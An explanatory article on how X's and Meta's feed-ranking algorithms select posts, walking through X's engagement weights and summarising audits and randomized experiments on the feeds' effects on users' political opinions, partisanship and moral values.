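# How recommender systems change users' political and moral views, and who should control the change

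## How a feed chooses posts, and what it might change in a reader

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all use one. Unlike a search engine, it usually does not need a query, which makes it useful for news, since people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes recommender systems from content moderation, in which moderators remove items that break the rules. The recommender system chooses among the items that remain.

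Recommender systems go back to Tapestry, a program that researchers at Xerox PARC presented in 1992, which used people's reactions to documents to help others filter them. Paul Resnick and Hal Varian supplied the name "recommender systems" in 1997. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026) objects to the name, arguing that it suggests a helpful adviser and draws attention away from the systems' influence on what people come to prefer. The extent of that influence is a factual question, and answering it starts with how the software picks a post.

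### From thousands of posts to one screen

A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so its software first narrows them down quickly and then evaluates the remainder more carefully. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* says that YouTube's first step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower model then scores each of these for the particular user.

Most companies keep secret the details of how their feeds choose posts. In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Engagement means recorded clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. X (2026) has since documented the whole procedure for choosing posts in its "For You" feed.

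When a user opens that feed, the software looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow. It gathers recent posts from those accounts and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To choose the latter, it turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked.

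A larger model, adapted from the Grok chatbot model, then estimates how likely this user is to do various things with each post. X's list has fifteen of them, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, and also tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the weight for that action, and adds up the results:

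score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight X assigns to it. Unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

In August 2026 X released the weights as well, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today reported that a predicted like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5, while "not interested" counted −43 and a report −234.

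Suppose a user follows a gardening account and a politician she can't stand, and both have just posted. The probabilities below are made up, the weights are X's, and any action not listed has a probability of zero.

| Predicted action | Weight | Gardener's tomatoes | Politician's jibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.10 | 2% → 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.05 | 8% → 0.40 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0% → 0 | 0.3% → −0.13 |
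| Score | | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The feed ranks the jibe first, although she is ten times more likely to like the tomato post. Nearly all of the jibe's score comes from the 8% chance that she will reply. But if the predicted chance that she will mark it "not interested" were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, the two posts would score about the same. The model bases its predictions on her past behaviour, so the ranking depends heavily on whether she tends to argue with posts that annoy her or dismiss them.

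*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes several adjustments made after the sum. For instance, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. (If our user did not follow the politician, the jibe's score would drop to 0.21 and it would still win.) The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35 of them.

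X has had this problem. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that draw people in by making them angry. To fix this, X raised the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when the two users follow each other. If the reader and the gardener followed each other, the tomato post would score 0.30, slightly more than the jibe. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but this is an insider's account of the company's own fix.

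These weights multiply predictions of what one viewer will do, not counts of the likes or reports a post has already received. So one report does not cancel 468 likes, as a claim that spread after the August release had it, based on dividing 234 by 0.5. Large weights also make up for rarity. Reports are so uncommon that a small weight on them would have no effect. For the same reason, weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like do not mean that X values replies ten times as much as likes. A post with twice the score also does not get twice the readers.

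The weights also keep changing. In 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to figures in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026 it counted as much as five. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick, reports that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43 to about −56. A study of X's feed in one year therefore covers only the weights used that year.

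### What people do and what they say they want

Before platforms ranked posts, users saw a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. An algorithmic feed adds posts from strangers and moves the posts of followed accounts up, down or out of sight. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both differences in the feeds of X users. Researchers who compare the two feeds are therefore comparing different sets of accounts as well as a different order. A chronological feed also has a slant, towards whoever posts most often, but it does not depend on how the user reacted to earlier posts.

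Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics of judging what people want by what they do. This ranking works in the sense that people stay longer on such feeds than on chronological ones, as *Compass* (2026) notes. Revealed preferences often differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) attributes this gap to two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and reflective. On this account, a feed that rewards quick reactions mostly records the fast kind. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard scores as unreliable. When the participants had to put together a feed for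 an invented person, they picked better sources and found the result more satisfying. The researchers deliberately excluded four people who showed no gap, so the study describes what the gap is like for those who have it but doesn't measure how common it is.

Survey answers and clicks are both imperfect evidence of what readers want. People answer surveys partly to look good, and no platform can ask about every post. Clicks are plentiful but ambiguous. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. Some signals, such as tapping "not interested", fall between clicks and survey answers because they are actions that nearly state a preference.

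The measure used to rank posts visibly changes the feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set weights on values they cared about and software ranked posts to match. It found that the resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

### What a feed might change

A feed could change quite different things in the person who reads it:

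- attention, or which subjects they read and think about;
- beliefs about events, such as whether prosecutors have charged a politician;
- issue opinions, meaning views on policies and current events, such as whether the charges are fair;
- partisanship, the party they identify with, and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other;
- moral values, what they hold to be right or important;
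- tastes, what they enjoy and want more of;
- their understanding of who they are.

Evidence that a feed changes one of these does not show that it changes another. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, some users' issue opinions moved while their partisanship and affective polarization did not, so whether it is right to say that X "changes people's politics" depends on which of these is meant. A single survey question can also fall under two items on the list. The same researchers asked people to rank policy areas by priority. Someone who has read a lot about immigration might rank it higher without changing their mind about what to do, which looks at least as much like a shift of attention as a shift of opinion.

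A person can start writing angrier posts without changing their moral convictions, so a researcher who collects only the posts cannot tell whether those convictions have changed. Similarly, a person may watch more of something because they have come to like it or because the feed keeps showing it.

### Three questions in one claim

People often say that platforms shape people, and Milano, Taddeo and Floridi's *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* treats it as a background fact that these systems "shape user preferences and guide choices". The claim tends to mix three questions: whether feeds change people, whether anyone intends them to, and who should control the change.

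A feed could change users' opinions without anyone intending it to. None of the fifteen predictions in X's formula concerns what a user will come to believe, so opinions could shift as a by-product that nobody wanted. An owner could also adjust the ranking to shift them deliberately. A system that plans ahead might even learn to change its users because doing so helps it meet its objective, without any person having had the idea. Effect and intent therefore need separate evidence, since a leaked plan, for example, would not show that the plan worked. No experiment can settle who ought to control these changes. An accidental change may need oversight as much as a deliberate one, and some people may welcome either kind.

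### How to read an experiment

Experiments can show whether feeds change people. Comparing users of chronological and algorithmic feeds is not enough, because people who choose a chronological feed probably differ from other users to begin with. Stray and colleagues add that the effects of the software are hard to separate from the effects of what users write, read and share.

Random assignment deals with the first difficulty. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. This makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

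Some participants did not keep to their assigned feed, though about 85% said they used it always or most of the time. The researchers still analyzed everyone in the group they had been randomly assigned to, a method called intention-to-treat, because dropping those who switched feeds would have made the groups dissimilar again. The result therefore probably understates the effect on people who kept to their assigned feed.

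Researchers report such effects in percentage points or in standard deviations (s.d.). Among users who had been on the chronological feed, about 33% of those who stayed on it held what the study counted as anti-Zelensky views, compared with about 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, a difference of 7.4 percentage points. Because surveys use different scales, researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. For a yes-or-no answer that a third of people give, one standard deviation is about 47 percentage points, so 7.4 points is roughly 0.16 s.d.

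The algorithmic feed moved the study's broader index of attitudes to the war in Ukraine by 0.12 s.d. in the pro-Kremlin direction. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. By the usual convention, 0.2 s.d. is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, accepts the label "small" in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), but points out that the effects appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. Seven weeks of data cannot show whether the effect keeps growing at that rate. The average also doesn't show whether everybody moved slightly or a few people moved a lot.

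The 95% confidence interval for the Ukraine index runs from 0.03 to 0.21 s.d., so the data are consistent with an effect close to zero or one nearly twice the headline figure. The interval matters even more when a study finds no effect, because a narrow interval around zero rules out all but tiny effects, while a wide one means only that the study was too small to tell. Gauthier and colleagues report a narrow interval for partisanship, but it rules out larger effects only over the seven weeks of the experiment. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, and an experiment of this length could not have detected such a slow change.

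## Which political and moral posts the ranking promotes

Researchers audit a feed's ranking by comparing the posts an algorithmic feed shows with those a chronological feed would have shown. They say that ranking "amplifies" whatever appears more often in the algorithmic feed. Audits measure exposure, so they can establish that a feed contains more angry posts than it otherwise would, but not that reading them changed anyone's mind. All the audits below are of Twitter or X, so they are evidence about one company's ranking at particular dates.

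### Politicians and news outlets

The largest audit came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one, a group that came to include nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users on the algorithmic feed. For any set of posts, they calculated

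amplification = (share of algorithmic-feed users who saw at least one of the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did − 1) × 100%

A value of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled the audience.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, covering April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of its counterpart on the left. The difference was not statistically significant in the seventh, Germany. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and was also large in the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour).

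However, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, every politician reaches 10 users on the chronological feed with no overlap, and ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20. If the first party's politicians still reach different people, the party's audience grows from 20 to 40. If the second party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, its audience stays at 20. Ranking has amplified all four politicians equally, but it has doubled the first party's audience and left the second's unchanged. The finding about parties therefore concerns how many different people see something from a party, and doesn't show that the software favoured individual conservatives.

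Parties at the political extremes, such as Vox in Spain and both Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. The results for news outlets were less clear. Under the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political bias, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under the ratings of another company, Ad Fontes Media, ranking amplified the partisan left clearly less than the other categories. The two companies largely agree about right-wing outlets and differ mostly about left-wing ones, so the size of the gap between left and right depends on which ratings are used.

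The comparison was imperfect because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the algorithmic feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. They could not explain why the ranking promoted the right more than the left. Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter wrote that it was much harder to establish why this happened than what was happening (quoted in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’*, 2021).

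Outside researchers have no such control group, so some ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) did this with 463 French users and compared the posts they saw with everything published by the accounts they followed. The slant depended on the user's own politics. For left and centre-left users, ranking amplified like-minded accounts by 21% and cut the visibility of right-leaning ones by 31%. For centre-right users, it cut the visibility of like-minded accounts by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%, though the interval for that last figure runs from 31% to 168% because the sample had only 33 such users.

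About 37% of the posts in these feeds came from strangers, meaning accounts the user didn't follow, and these had a different slant from posts by followed accounts. In far-left users' feeds, far-right posts were about four times as common among posts from strangers as among posts from followed accounts. An audit that counts only posts from followed accounts would miss this difference.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared the X feeds of left-leaning, right-leaning and politically balanced accounts during the 2024 US election. Compared with balanced accounts, left-leaning accounts saw more posts from left-aligned figures and fewer from Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Right-leaning accounts saw more posts from right-wing influencers. This is consistent with the earlier result from inside Twitter, because a feed can show each user more of their own side and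 still spread one party's posts further overall. The seven-week experiment on X in 2023 also found that the algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts.

### Anger and hostility

In early 2023, about 2.2% of posts from the accounts the French volunteers followed contained insults, threats or obscenities. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the proportion in the volunteers' feeds was 49% higher, or roughly one post in 31 instead of one in 45.

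Such counts don't show whether people wanted those posts. Someone might follow an account for its angriest posts and be glad when the software picks them out. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore asked users directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts from each person's algorithmic feed, along with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these posts in random order and reported what emotions each post's author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. They also judged each political post's leaning and its hostility to political opponents.

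Posts from the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (0.47 s.d.), and the difference was larger among political posts (0.75 s.d.). The political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents (0.24 s.d. each). After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side (0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own (0.08 s.d.). The algorithmic feed's posts made people both happier (0.12 s.d.) and angrier (0.27 s.d.). The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that wants users to come back would try to please them.

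Participants said they wanted posts from the algorithmic feed slightly more than posts from the chronological feed overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations).

Readers may misjudge an author's anger, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts. The results were similar. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. A more basic limit is that they reported their feelings right after reading each post, so the study leaves open whether the dislike of the other side lasted.

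They also point out that the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because ranking can influence it too. People tend to follow accounts that ranking has already shown them, and writers may learn to produce whatever ranking promotes. The full effect of ranking on what people see could therefore be larger than the audit measured.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Because participants had rated every post, Milli and colleagues could construct the feed each person would have seen if it were based on stated preferences. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. They then chose the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

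The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithmic one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats and about as many aimed at Republicans. There was also no significant difference between the two feeds in how posts made readers feel about either side. Ranking posts by stated preferences may also have narrowed what readers saw.

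The trade-off might be smaller on a real platform. The software had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and there may have been few civil posts from the other side among them. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to opponents, which greatly reduced such hostility without giving people more posts from their own side than the existing feeds did. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a tie-breaking rule can change the ranking a lot while still respecting what users said.

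The researchers asked about one post at a time, which may also have contributed. The young adults Kim and colleagues interviewed thought about a feed as a whole, including whether it had a balance of perspectives. Questions about single posts can't measure a preference for balance, because someone might reject each post from the other side and still object to a feed that contained none.

Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to hesitate here, because the algorithmic feed keeps people on the site longer. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests that time spent is an incomplete measure of even the company's own interest. In that experiment, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than ones based on what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent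 and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

### Posts sorted by the values they express

Anger and party are only two ways to classify a post. Another comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His theory has 19 of them, arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values fit together and opposite ones pull against each other. They fall into four groups:

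- self-transcendence, such as caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature;
- conservation, such as tradition, following rules and keeping society safe;
- openness to change, such as thinking for oneself and seeking new experiences;
- self-enhancement, such as achievement and power.

"Conservation" here means preserving the social order. Protecting the environment belongs to self-transcendence.

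In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this scheme to audit the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The participants stated their values, and a browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model then estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers examined which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in the For You feed, so their results leave out posts from accounts the participants didn't follow.

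Labelling posts in this way is difficult. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people to rate the values in 5,211 posts and found little agreement. Raters agreed that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others, but disagreed about whether it expressed humility. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. The researchers therefore built a model that adapts to each person after seeing a few of their ratings, and its predictions matched a person's judgements better than other people's ratings did. The 2026 audit used this method, so its labels estimate how readers see a post rather than describe fixed properties of the text.

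X's ranking most strongly amplified posts that expressed conservation values, and somewhat amplified those that expressed openness to change. It demoted posts that expressed self-enhancement and, even more, those that expressed self-transcendence. Among individual values, it most amplified following rules, the safety of society and tradition, and most demoted caring and dependability.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare this pattern with what users cared about. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking amplified values in exactly the order of their importance to the user, −1 would mean the reverse order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was −0.15, with an interval from −0.169 to −0.132, so X tended to amplify posts expressing values that its users held less important. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the interval excludes 0, but the relation is weak, and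 knowing what someone values would be little help in predicting what X promotes.

The table gives average correlations with users' stated values, by party.

| Posts compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts amplified by ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts amplified by ranking, replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
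| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People of both parties followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and the mismatch arose when X selected from those accounts' posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and the replication supports the conclusion that the ranking ran against Democrats' values and was roughly neutral towards those of Republicans. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers wrote that the misalignment was more than four times as great for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero, and the figure changed sign in the replication.

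It is less clear that X treated the two groups differently. The paper describes taking the amplification figures from a regression across all participants, so the correlation appears to compare each person's values with what X promoted overall, not with what it promoted in that person's feed. If X promoted posts about tradition and rules to everyone, and Republicans cared more about tradition, there would be a party gap even if X treated both groups the same way.

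### Replies that are objections

Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to replies. The table shows that people mostly repost and like posts that fit their values. The posts they reply to fit less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. On this account, when a Democrat argues with a post, the software predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the Democrat more of them, which leads to more arguing.

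Researchers had already suggested a similar explanation for the tilt that Twitter found in 2021. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021) calculated how far replies and quotations, which are often critical, outnumbered plain reposts for posts by members of the US Congress. Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, two Democratic senators who had blocked their own party's bills, ranked highest, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. The researchers stressed that this did not prove that Twitter's software was responding to the mockery.

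The evidence for the loop is thin. The 2026 study's data on individual engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the finding about replies rests on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The loop would also have to operate for each user and build up over time, but the study collected feeds once and recorded engagement for the following day. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein also told 404 Media that there might simply be more right-wing content on X.

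X's former head of product said that reply predictions were the largest source of ragebait, which supports the explanation. But Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter in early 2023 showed far fewer of the posts that drew the most replies per view. Both can be true, because the study counted replies across all users, while the ranking formula uses a prediction for each viewer. Still, attracting replies clearly did not guarantee reach.

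A repost is thus a fairly good sign that a post matches the user's values, a like is a weaker sign, and a reply is almost no evidence either way. Stanford HAI overstated the study's finding when it wrote that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That fits some replies, but most engagement consisted of likes and reposts, which went mainly to posts in line with users' values.

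People can also want to see a post that clashes with their values. Someone who cares most about protecting nature may want to know that a politician has called for draining a wetland, and may be glad of the chance to object. Epstein and colleagues compared posts with a list of values, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted posts like the ones they were shown. Milli and colleagues' finding on political posts is therefore more direct evidence that the ranking gave people political posts they did not want.

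## What happens to opinions when the algorithm is switched on or off

The audits examined only what people read. The largest experiments on political attitudes changed the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users and found almost no effect. The seven-week experiment on X did find an effect, but only in people who started out without the algorithm.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

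Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with 17 outside academics. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the results. The experiments ran from late September to late December.

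In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users from the usual feed to a chronological one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. In a third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed.

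| Change to the Facebook feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Political content up 15%, untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31% | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Such posts down from 54% to 36% of the feed | None detected |

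Some of these percentage changes look large because they start from a low base. Content from untrustworthy sources, for instance, rose from 2.6% of Facebook feeds to about 4.4%. Even so, people on the chronological feed used the platform less. They spent 37% more time there each day than the average monthly user, while those on the usual feed spent 73% more, so the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the usual-feed group.

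The samples were large enough to make the null results informative. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) or more in either direction on all eight of their main attitude measures, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. They also found no effects in the particular groups they examined, such as people with extreme views or people who had been seeing mostly content from their own side.

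The experiments could still have missed very small effects. Before the results came out, Dean Eckles, a researcher who had worked for Facebook until 2017, wrote down his predictions, which put every effect on survey answers at 0.02 s.d. or smaller (Eckles, 2023, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*). An effect of 0.02 s.d. would move someone in the middle of the group by less than one percentile. Most of his predictions fell within the experiments' margins of error, but zero did too.

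He also points to one effect that did appear. People on the chronological feed knew slightly less about the news (by 0.035 s.d., interval 0.008 to 0.061). That estimate is unweighted, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge in their main analysis, which weights participants to resemble the platforms' American users and is less precise.

Such large changes to a feed may have left attitudes unchanged for several reasons. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and other websites. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Joe Biden by the autumn of 2020. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects findings like these to a long tradition of communication research which holds that the media usually have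 minimal effects on opinion.

But all three experiments took something away from people who had used Facebook for years, and none could reverse the effects of that use. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they warn that increasing it might worsen polarization more than reducing it helps. A later experiment on X made this concern more pressing.

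### Meta's emergency changes

In November 2020, while the experiments were running, Meta changed the feed that served as the comparison. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Outsiders know little about most of them. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Meta's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November, while the experiments were still running.

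In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that these measures had distorted the results of the chronological-feed experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, which could suggest that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during roughly the same period. They concluded that much of the apparent protection may have come from the measures, which Meta later withdrew.

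The two percentages are not directly comparable. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated violations on record, whereas Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also compared periods instead of random groups, so other events after the election could have affected their figure. Their criticism about exposure is still convincing, because the experiment measured a version of Facebook's ranking that existed for only a few months.

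The implications for opinions are less clear. The emergency measures probably widened the difference between the two feeds in how much untrustworthy news they showed, which should have made an effect on opinions easier to find. But the measures also targeted hateful posts, which would have narrowed the difference in incivility, since the algorithmic feed contained more of it than the chronological one. The measures could therefore have hidden an effect on opinions, but nobody has shown that they did.

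The independence of the research is also disputed. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). According to Courthouse News, he also said that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes to the algorithm, even though Facebook had announced them publicly.

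The researchers stand by their results and note that they had warned a different ranking system might produce different ones. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, by two academics from the project (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), rejects the charge that the project gave Meta control over how to code the variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classification software makes findings hard to replicate. The experiment on like-minded sources did rely on such software, since a Facebook program estimated who was liberal and who was conservative. That is a reason to want outside replications, but it doesn't show that the estimates were wrong.

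Research on YouTube has also contributed to the impression that recommendations matter little. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which software shows people more and more of what they already agree with. The YouTube study, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used bots in place of viewers, so it could measure which videos the software recommends but not whether they change people's opinions.

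### Switching the algorithm on at X

In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore switch the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, which the Meta experiments had not done, and they could do it without the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited active American users in July. A first survey was completed by 6,043 of them, and a second, about seven weeks later, by 4,965.

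The study combined two experiments. About a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed, and among them the researchers compared 580 people assigned to switch the algorithm on with 626 who kept the chronological feed. Among the rest, they compared 1,841 people who switched the algorithm off with 1,918 who kept it on. The striking result came from the smaller experiment, in which people switched the algorithm on.

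| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Holds anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

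The first row covers which problems people thought most important, and counts inflation, immigration and crime as Republican priorities. The second combines several objections to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, such as that they undermined democracy or were meant to stop his campaign. In every row, switching the algorithm on made a difference larger than chance would usually produce, but switching it off did not.

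Switching the algorithm on moved policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.02 to 0.20) and views on the Trump investigations by 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16). Both intervals come close to zero, and a researcher who tests enough outcomes will find a few such results by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), which is firmer evidence than the result for any one of its parts.

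The combined index of partisanship and affective polarization barely moved in either experiment (−0.004 s.d. when the algorithm was switched on, 0.002 when it was switched off). Costa writes in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that users adjusted the opinions that did change "without necessarily realizing why". That may be true, but the researchers report no measure of whether participants noticed a change in themselves.

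Weak data is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off showed no effect, because that experiment had three times as many participants as the one that switched it on. Its estimate for the combined index was 0.017 s.d. in the conservative direction, and the reported figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The experiment would easily have detected a shift of 0.12 s.d. back to the left. Roland Hodler and the other researchers found the asymmetry "very surprising at first", according to the University of St.Gallen.

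### Who moved

Nearly all of the change in views was among Republicans and Independents, not Democrats. The objections to the Trump investigations whose support changed most were ones few people held at first, which suggests the algorithm mostly affected people already loyal to Trump.

This is a weaker finding than the average effect. If Republicans and Independents chose the chronological feed about as often as everybody else, each comparison group contained only a little over 300 of them. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Merging Republicans with Independents also makes it hard to tell whether the algorithm persuaded undecided people or confirmed the views of those already convinced. On the Trump question, Democrats had little room to shift in a liberal direction, because almost none of them called the investigations unacceptable to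 begin with.

The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but without earlier answers, nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds.

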